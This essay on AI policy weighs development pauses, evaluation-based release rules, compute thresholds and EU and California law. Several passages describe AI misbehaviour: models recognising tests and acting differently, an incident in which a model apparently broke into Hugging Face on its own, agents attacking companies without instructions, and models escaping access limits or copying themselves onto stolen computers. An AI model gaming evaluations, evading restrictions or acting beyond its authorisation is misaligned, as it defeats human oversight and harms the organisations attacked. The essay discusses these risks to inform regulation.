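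Trump accepted some guardrails in principle but has said little about which ones. Campaigners probably deserve part of the credit, but the Hugging Face break-in, appeals from company leaders and the approaching midterm elections also pushed him towards accepting them. Senator Bernie Sanders had been pressing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and Berkowitz suggests that companies may have backed a slowdown to avoid something harsher. If so, a radical demand made a moderate one look better, as in some of the experiments on protest groups.

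Some in the industry had organised against regulation well before this. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than 100 million dollars. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a fairly modest safety law. Anthropic later gave 20 million dollars to an opposing group. Blanket opposition to a technology may provoke more resistance than a targeted restriction, but sponsoring a modest law did not protect Bores.

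### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

The most careful arguments that a pause could backfire often come from people who take the danger of AI seriously. Nick Bostrom supports some targeted pauses but fears that temporary restraint could become permanent, a hazard he also lists in his paper on timing. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose makes a harsher version of this argument. Belrose doubts that governments could ever establish an effective global pause, and argues that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make a permanent worldwide tyranny more likely.

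Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. In November 2026, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

The surveillance a ban needs depends mainly on how long it lasts. Only a few companies can now afford to train the most advanced models, and they do it in data centers that use as much power as a city, so inspectors could find them. But computing gets cheaper. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* quotes Belrose's calculation that if chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it rises 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 4 million in twenty years, even without better methods,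 and checking a few dozen sites would no longer be enough.

Improving chips create a second problem, which researchers call an overhang. If a long pause ended suddenly, companies could use all the improved chips at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without the pause. PauseAI doubts this would happen, but says it would also pause the relevant improvements in chips. Its longer-term proposals include limits on publishing better training methods. Fixing each weakness in the pause therefore means widening it, and a restriction that began with a few giant models could end up covering much of computing. A six-month pause would create little overhang, since chips would improve by only about 15% in that time.

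wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, fears the opposite. On this account, rapid progress depends on a flow of investment that feeds on its own momentum. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and might not return, and humanity could lose its best chance of ever building superintelligence. Something like this happened to nuclear power, where engineers retired and factories closed.

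The two fears conflict. If chips keep getting cheaper, restarting AI development gets easier every year, whereas restarting reactor construction got harder. An investment slump might delay superintelligence by many years but seems unlikely to prevent it forever. A permanent halt would require governments to keep enforcing it.

Some past scientific moratoriums ended within a few years, while others have lasted. Scientists ended the gene-splicing pause after about seven months. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the halt in 2017. But many countries still ban human cloning and the editing of genes that children would inherit, and they show no sign of lifting the bans. In the first two cases, scientists wanted to resume and had enough influence to press for it. Hardly anyone lobbies for human cloning. AI companies have far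 more money and influence than either group of scientists, so an AI pause is less likely to become permanent than the European halt on GM crops, which industry resisted weakly. It is also more likely to end too soon.

### Whether to build a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues against building a mass movement around AI safety. One danger is that the movement's founders cannot choose its demands. People who join because of electricity bills or lost jobs have no particular reason to care whether a new model can help make a virus, and they may keep opposing AI after researchers have solved that problem. Politicians may also come to see safety as one party's cause.

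Others want the broadest possible coalition. Both Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the superintelligence statement. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced shared principles on AI backed by conservative, progressive and civil society groups, a month after launching a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal rules. A coalition like this offers some protection against losing influence the way American environmentalism did when it became tied to one party.

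AI risk advocacy also has to find reasons that everyone shares. The publicity for the superintelligence statement lists lost jobs, lost freedoms and loss of control alongside extinction, and PauseAI supports a ban on training AI with copyrighted material partly because it would slow progress. A rule is hard to end when its supporters have an ulterior purpose, because meeting its stated aim would not satisfy them. The European campaign against GM crops similarly grew out of worries about food safety, American companies and farming.

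Both sides have a point, and their arguments partly concern different goals. European governments blocked GM approvals because of public anger, which a few expert advisers could not have produced. Public pressure is also better at getting ministers to act on a definition of dangerous capabilities, though experts are better placed to write it.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagrees with this argument because he thinks too little reaction to AI is far more likely than too much, and would do far more harm. The first of these claims fits the record so far. None of the campaigns has stopped a leading company from training its models, while several of the dangers they warned about have become easier to observe.

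The second half depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, said in November that there is a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until security and safety methods are ready. If the 50% were all risk of extinction, and safety work cut that risk by at least 10% a year, waiting for years would be best even under Bostrom's formula, which counts only people alive today.

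A rough calculation suggests that Bensinger's view does not need such a high figure. About 31 million people die in six months. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, and a six-month pause delayed this by six months, about 3 million more people would die. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,600. The main disagreement is over whether it would achieve even that much. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraint as one of three things that safety depends on, alongside progress in safety methods and the ability to measure risk. If the other two do not improve, a pause achieves very little.

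Even if the public may react too little to AI, not every kind of alarm is useful, because people can worry too much about one risk and too little about another. A town that blocks a data centre because of its water use does nothing to prevent the next Hugging Face incident, and its residents may feel that they have dealt with AI.

### Is AI going the way of nuclear power?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, has long doubted the danger from AI. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He now warns that exaggerated fear could do to AI what it did to nuclear power. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues similarly in *The Conservative Futurist* (2023) that America lost decades of growth by turning against risk in the 1970s.

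AI shows no general stall so far. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from about 800 million a year earlier. Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time in November, a week after the lawsuit. Americans report using AI more even as they like it less. That was never true of nuclear power, because electricity from a reactor looks the same as any other. People can see what a chatbot does for them, as European patients could with insulin from GM bacteria.

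AI has not stalled so far, but a stall remains possible. American utilities were still ordering dozens of reactors in 1973, so the industry's order book at the end of that year showed no sign of a stall. Europe halted new GM crops less than three years after the first GM soybeans arrived. However, most AI companies do not need a licence to release a model in the United States, so opponents have no approval process to block. They are most likely to cause a stall where companies do need permission, above all for data centres.

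A training pause would also do less immediate harm than closing reactors did. When Germany switched off eight plants, coal stations started replacing them within days. If companies stopped training new models, people could keep using the existing ones but would miss out on better ones. That is closer to a utility not ordering a reactor. Such losses can grow very large over decades, but they start small, which leaves time to notice a mistake.

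OpenAI has already imposed and ended a small restriction on itself. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend, Reuters reported at the time. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay covered one product and lasted weeks, and customers had other models in the meantime, much as Americans had other vaccines during the Johnson & Johnson pause. But OpenAI wrote and ran the tests itself and decided when a model had passed.

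## Tests for aiming AI risk advocacy at dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was narrow and brief, like most of the justified precautions of the past. Both the justified precautions and the harmful ones suggest seven questions to ask about any proposal to restrict AI.

### Seven questions

One test is whether a proposal names a hazard or a whole category of technology. The EU's 1990 law on GM organisms defined them by the method used to make them, so the rules later covered gene-edited plants too. A rule on AI systems that help people make viruses is less likely to be too broad in this way than a rule on AI in general.

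One test is how large the harm would be and whether people could undo it. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, which justified limits before the science was complete. But delay can also do permanent harm, as it did to any child who died of rotavirus because RotaShield never reached them. Backers of a restriction should apply this test to the delay it would cause as well as to the danger it is meant to prevent.

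One question is whether there is a mechanism for the claimed danger and, more importantly, a test that could show whether the danger is real. Frances Kelsey was right about thalidomide without knowing how it damaged limbs, and researchers could refute the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism by comparing autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

One test is what people will use instead if a campaign succeeds. Coal replaced much of Germany's nuclear power. With AI, people may turn to the same technology from a less careful developer, such as a rival company or a foreign laboratory, or to a model that anyone can download.

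One test is who bears the burden of a delay. Paul Berg and his colleagues mostly postponed their own experiments, but when India's environment minister stopped Bt brinjal, the burden fell on farmers who went on spraying insecticide.

One test is whether advocates say what evidence would end the restriction they propose. American regulators had expert advisers review the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and lifted their pause after ten days. Sweden suspended whooping cough vaccination and waited 17 years for a better vaccine.

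One test is whether the backers correct their errors in public, as the National Institutes of Health did when it relaxed its gene-splicing rules. OpenAI did so on a smaller scale with GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 it withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but the warning still hurts the credibility of people who made it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, who brought up GPT-2 in September to mock Amodei, a senior researcher at OpenAI in 2019.

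### Evaluations and the commitments tied to them

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do a specific dangerous thing. To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators can give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare how well each group does on a harmless task that needs similar skills. To test hacking, they can have the model attack a sealed copy of a company's network and see whether it breaks in. Evaluators also test safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model ignore its restrictions.

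Under an evaluation-based commitment, a developer says in advance which test result would count as dangerous. The developer can release a model that falls short of that result, but holds back one that reaches it until the safeguards pass a test of their own. The condition for lifting the restriction is therefore set from the start, and only models with the dangerous capability are delayed.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, extends the idea to the whole industry. When one company's model fails an evaluation, other developers also pause related work until they reach set safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, in which companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit to a single auditor, or face a legal duty to test and pause. Voluntary pausing is the easiest to start but also to abandon. An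 agreement between rivals might break competition law, the obstacle Amodei hopes governments will remove.

Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 after the American government objected to a jailbreak. FGS Global (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The two sides then began working on a common way to judge jailbreaks, so they were writing the conditions for lifting the restriction after it had started. Since people can find a jailbreak in almost any model with enough effort, a workable rule has to specify how much effort it should take.

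### Computing power as a proxy

Testing every AI system would be expensive, so legislators need a quick way to choose which ones to test. Most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It is an easily measured proxy for dangerous capabilities, much as a child's height is a proxy for whether a fairground ride's safety bar will hold them. Developers know the number before training starts, inspectors can estimate it from the chips and electricity used, and small companies can tell that they are exempt.

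Training compute becomes a worse proxy for danger over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. AI now does part of this research, so the fall has probably been faster. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers with little computing, and a small model trained only on data about viruses might be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while catching more and more ordinary ones. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security.

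Some legislators also use criteria other than computing power. California and New York place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, though startups dispute that this frees them from extra burdens, according to Lawfare. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by what it can do, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Capability is a more direct measure of danger, but somebody has to test a model to learn whether the law requires testing it. It would be better to use computing power to decide which models to test, then restrict models based on the results.

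### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not let the state stop a release, so a false warning would mean little more than paperwork for a company.

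The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally dangerous. Developers of any model classed as a systemic risk must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

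These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and have a model taken off the market, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

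The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and its rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys until August 2028. The duties for the largest models kept their original dates, as the National Law Review notes.

Enforcement has started slowly. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. His criticism is fair, since the Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the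 Commission had no power to enforce it in July.

### What Amodei has proposed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why his company had earlier asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous but not how, so detailed rules would probably have aimed at the wrong things. He thought the dangers were now definite enough for binding rules, which he compared to those for aircraft. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds.

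The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic recommends reviewing who is covered every year and says a capability threshold may eventually have to replace the one for computing power. Under OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, evaluators could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what such a plan needs, including agreed thresholds and qualified assessors, does not exist yet.

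In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Evaluators could certify themselves, although the June framework had suggested licensing them and warned that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators. Safety advocates objected strongly, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

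By November his proposals had broadened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law with risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace overall. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to help build the next. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

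A fixed wait has more effect the faster AI develops. If each new generation of models takes three months, a 14-day wait adds about 15% to the time between generations. If AI cut the three months to two weeks, the same wait would double that time. Even if training took no time at all, a company could produce at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

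According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Both measures have conditions for ending, but Anthropic decides whether it has met them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. That is a good reason to want outside evaluators with real power. Most of Amodei's proposals include them, but the leaked draft weakened them.

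### Four proposals scored

The table scores four proposals on the seven questions, with 2 for a good answer, 1 for a partial or disputed one and 0 for a poor one.

- Release rule: no company may release a model that independent evaluators find gives real help in making a biological weapon until its safeguards pass a test.
- Slowdown: for six months, leading companies in democratic countries train no model more capable than their best one, and spend the time on an agreed list of safety work.
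- Superintelligence ban: the prohibition in the October 2025 statement, which would last until there is scientific consensus and strong public support.
- Data-centre moratorium: a county approves no new data centres for a year while it studies noise, water use and electricity bills.

| Question | Release rule | Slowdown | Superintelligence ban | Data-centre moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a hazard, not a category | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
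| Large harm that is hard to undo | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mechanism, and a test to settle it | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Substitutes are no worse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of delay falls fairly | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear end | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backers will correct errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the columns would be misleading because the questions are not equally important. Under the threshold formula, a large enough harm can justify a restriction that does badly on almost everything else.

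The release rule does best because it specifies one danger and ends when the safeguards work. It loses a point on substitutes because someone who wants a weapon could turn to a downloadable model. The burden falls mostly on the developer, whose customers can use other models in the meantime. But biologists with legitimate questions that the safeguards block would probably score the rule lower, as would anyone who doubts the tests. The last score depends on whether evaluators publish their mistakes as well as their warnings.

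The slowdown covers all frontier training, including models that would turn out harmless, but it affects only a few companies, and their customers keep the current models. Researchers can study today's systems during the six months, though there is no agreed way to tell whether they have learned enough. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a partial answer. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety work, which auditors would check, and publish nearly all of the results so that outsiders could judge what had been learned.

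People disagree most about substitutes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a company that stops alone would lose out to its competitors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says companies need no new rules and should hold products back until they are safe, but a company that does so may lose customers to one that does not. An agreement among democratic countries solves that problem but leaves out China, so the score depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause.

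The superintelligence ban leaves existing products alone, and its supporters can describe how a system more capable than people might escape control, but nobody can test such a system because none exists. The delay could lead to deaths if superintelligence would have cured diseases, though the requirement of public support gives the people affected some say. The ban scores 0 for its ending because no one has the job of declaring the scientific consensus needed to lift it. Its supporters could reply that a fixed end date would be worse, since the ban might run out before the problem was solved. That reply is strong if one thinks extinction is a serious possibility, but its strength also depends on how likely a temporary ban is to become permanent.

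The data-centre moratorium has a date, and engineers can measure noise and water use. But the harm is local and fairly easy to fix, and the ban covers every use of computing and may only move construction elsewhere. A resident worried about a dry well would reasonably score the harm higher. Amodei sees the hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic worries, and if he is right, reducing noise and water use will not end it.

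### Can anyone separate dangerous abilities from useful ones?

The strongest objection to targeted rules is that general ability may not split into safe and dangerous parts. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for engineers to fix can also find them for a thief. The knowledge of viruses needed to design a vaccine includes much of what a weapon-maker needs. Amodei's fourth category, automated research, is itself a general ability. The economics blog Noahpinion reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. The same skill would help to build more capable models.

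A list of named dangers can also leave out the most important one. CFCs passed tests for toxicity and flammability, but nobody was checking for damage to the ozone layer. Anthropic has met a milder version of this problem with its own safety policy. Amodei writes that with a rigid list, requirements that hardly matter may take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

A rule can restrict who has access to a capability even when it cannot separate the harmful uses from the useful ones. Ammonium nitrate is both a fertiliser and an explosive, so governments limit its strength and check who buys it in bulk. Similarly, an AI company can give verified security engineers a model that the public cannot use, and filter requests about viruses. A regulator can review the list of restricted capabilities every year.

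This works for misuse because there is a user to check. It does not work if the model itself causes the harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A company can restrict what the model can access, but a sufficiently capable model might get around the restrictions. Targeted rules are therefore a good response to people making weapons with AI but a weaker response to loss of control, where a limit on the pace of development is easier to defend.

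### Models that behave differently in tests

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI models might also behave differently when they recognise a test, without anyone programming them to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though not as well as people could. Newer models are probably better at it.

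A dangerous result is therefore much stronger evidence than a safe one. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on real roads, and the equivalent for AI is to watch models at work. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would classify a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model did it to get round monitoring, in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every leading company could also examine how developers trained a model, as well as question the finished product. If evaluators find that a model can recognise a test, the safest policy is to treat the test as failed.

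### Waiting for proof

Rules that wait for evidence work when officials can contain the harm once they see it, as with the Cutter polio vaccine. If a released virus were spreading, or copies of an AI system were running on thousands of stolen computers, the first clear evidence might come too late to contain the harm.

The wording of a rule therefore matters. Frances Kelsey was able to keep thalidomide off the American market because the company had to show that the drug was safe. If she had needed to convince a court of a foreseeable and imminent danger, as the leaked Anthropic draft required, she would almost certainly have lost, because she had no evidence that the drug harmed babies.

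A capability test is a partial answer because it detects a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. But the score that triggers action needs a safety margin below the dangerous level. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task doubles every four months and evaluators test it every six months. The score could grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the trigger should be no higher than about a third of the dangerous level. More frequent tests would allow a smaller margin and so cause fewer false alarms.

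### Narrow demands that win too little

Campaigners who ask only for modest rules may get even weaker ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American state bills and foreign laws up to June 2026, finds that the strongest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Supporters of targeted rules can point out that at least something passed, but critics can reply that such laws change very little. The leaked draft supports the critics more, since a company that publicly asks for tough rules was privately circulating a weaker version.

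However, a rule with a narrow scope can still be strict. The treaty on CFCs covered only a few chemicals at first, and its expert reviews led to a ban. AI campaigners should therefore ask for a rule with a narrow target, the power to stop a release, and a review that can tighten the rule as well as loosen it. Starting narrow is riskier for AI than it was for CFCs, because AI may improve a great deal between reviews.

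### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object from the other side. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which means limiting the damage from an accident or attack, whoever causes it. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic restrictions based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse.

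The containment building that limited the release at Three Mile Island is an example of resilience. For AI, resilience could mean patching software faster, checking orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling masks. These measures also protect against careless developers abroad, which a rule for American companies does not. They would be worth having even if every warning about AI proved false.

Events since April 2025 have weakened the prediction more than the advice. According to Constantin, Anthropic now says that AI is dramatically speeding up its own research, and agents that attack a company without instructions are hard to describe as tools under control. Resilience also has limits. Anthropic, which devotes the second part of its framework to resilience, points out that stockpiles and surveillance systems take years to build, and Amodei notes that attackers using biological weapons have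 a strong advantage over defenders. A restriction that gives governments time to build defences would therefore support resilience.

### When a broad but temporary limit passes

The 1955 halt to polio vaccination was broad because officials could not yet tell the safe batches from the dangerous ones, but it was short because inspectors could find out in weeks. Similarly, a broad limit on AI would pass the tests when the harm might be irreversible, no one can yet tell dangerous systems from safe ones, and a particular piece of work could make that possible.

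The limit should also let people keep using existing products, and it should lapse on a set date unless somebody outside the companies publishes reasons to renew it. It should be shorter than the lead that careful developers have over the rest. Constantin quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, so one company could pause briefly without falling behind, but governments would have to organise anything longer.

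A six-month slowdown would meet these conditions if the safety work were specified in advance and the main rivals took part. The 2023 pause letter met only some of them. An indefinite halt to all AI training would not meet them unless the chance of extinction were high enough to outweigh everything else.

A narrow test could also trigger a broad limit. BNN Bloomberg reports that Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its successors without human help but might be able to soon. Governments could agree now that if evaluators find a model that can, companies will stop using such models to develop new ones for a fixed period while the evaluators study it. The limit would apply to general ability because that is the source of the danger, but it would start only if that evidence appeared. If the warning proved false, the limit would never start, which would avoid most of its drawbacks.
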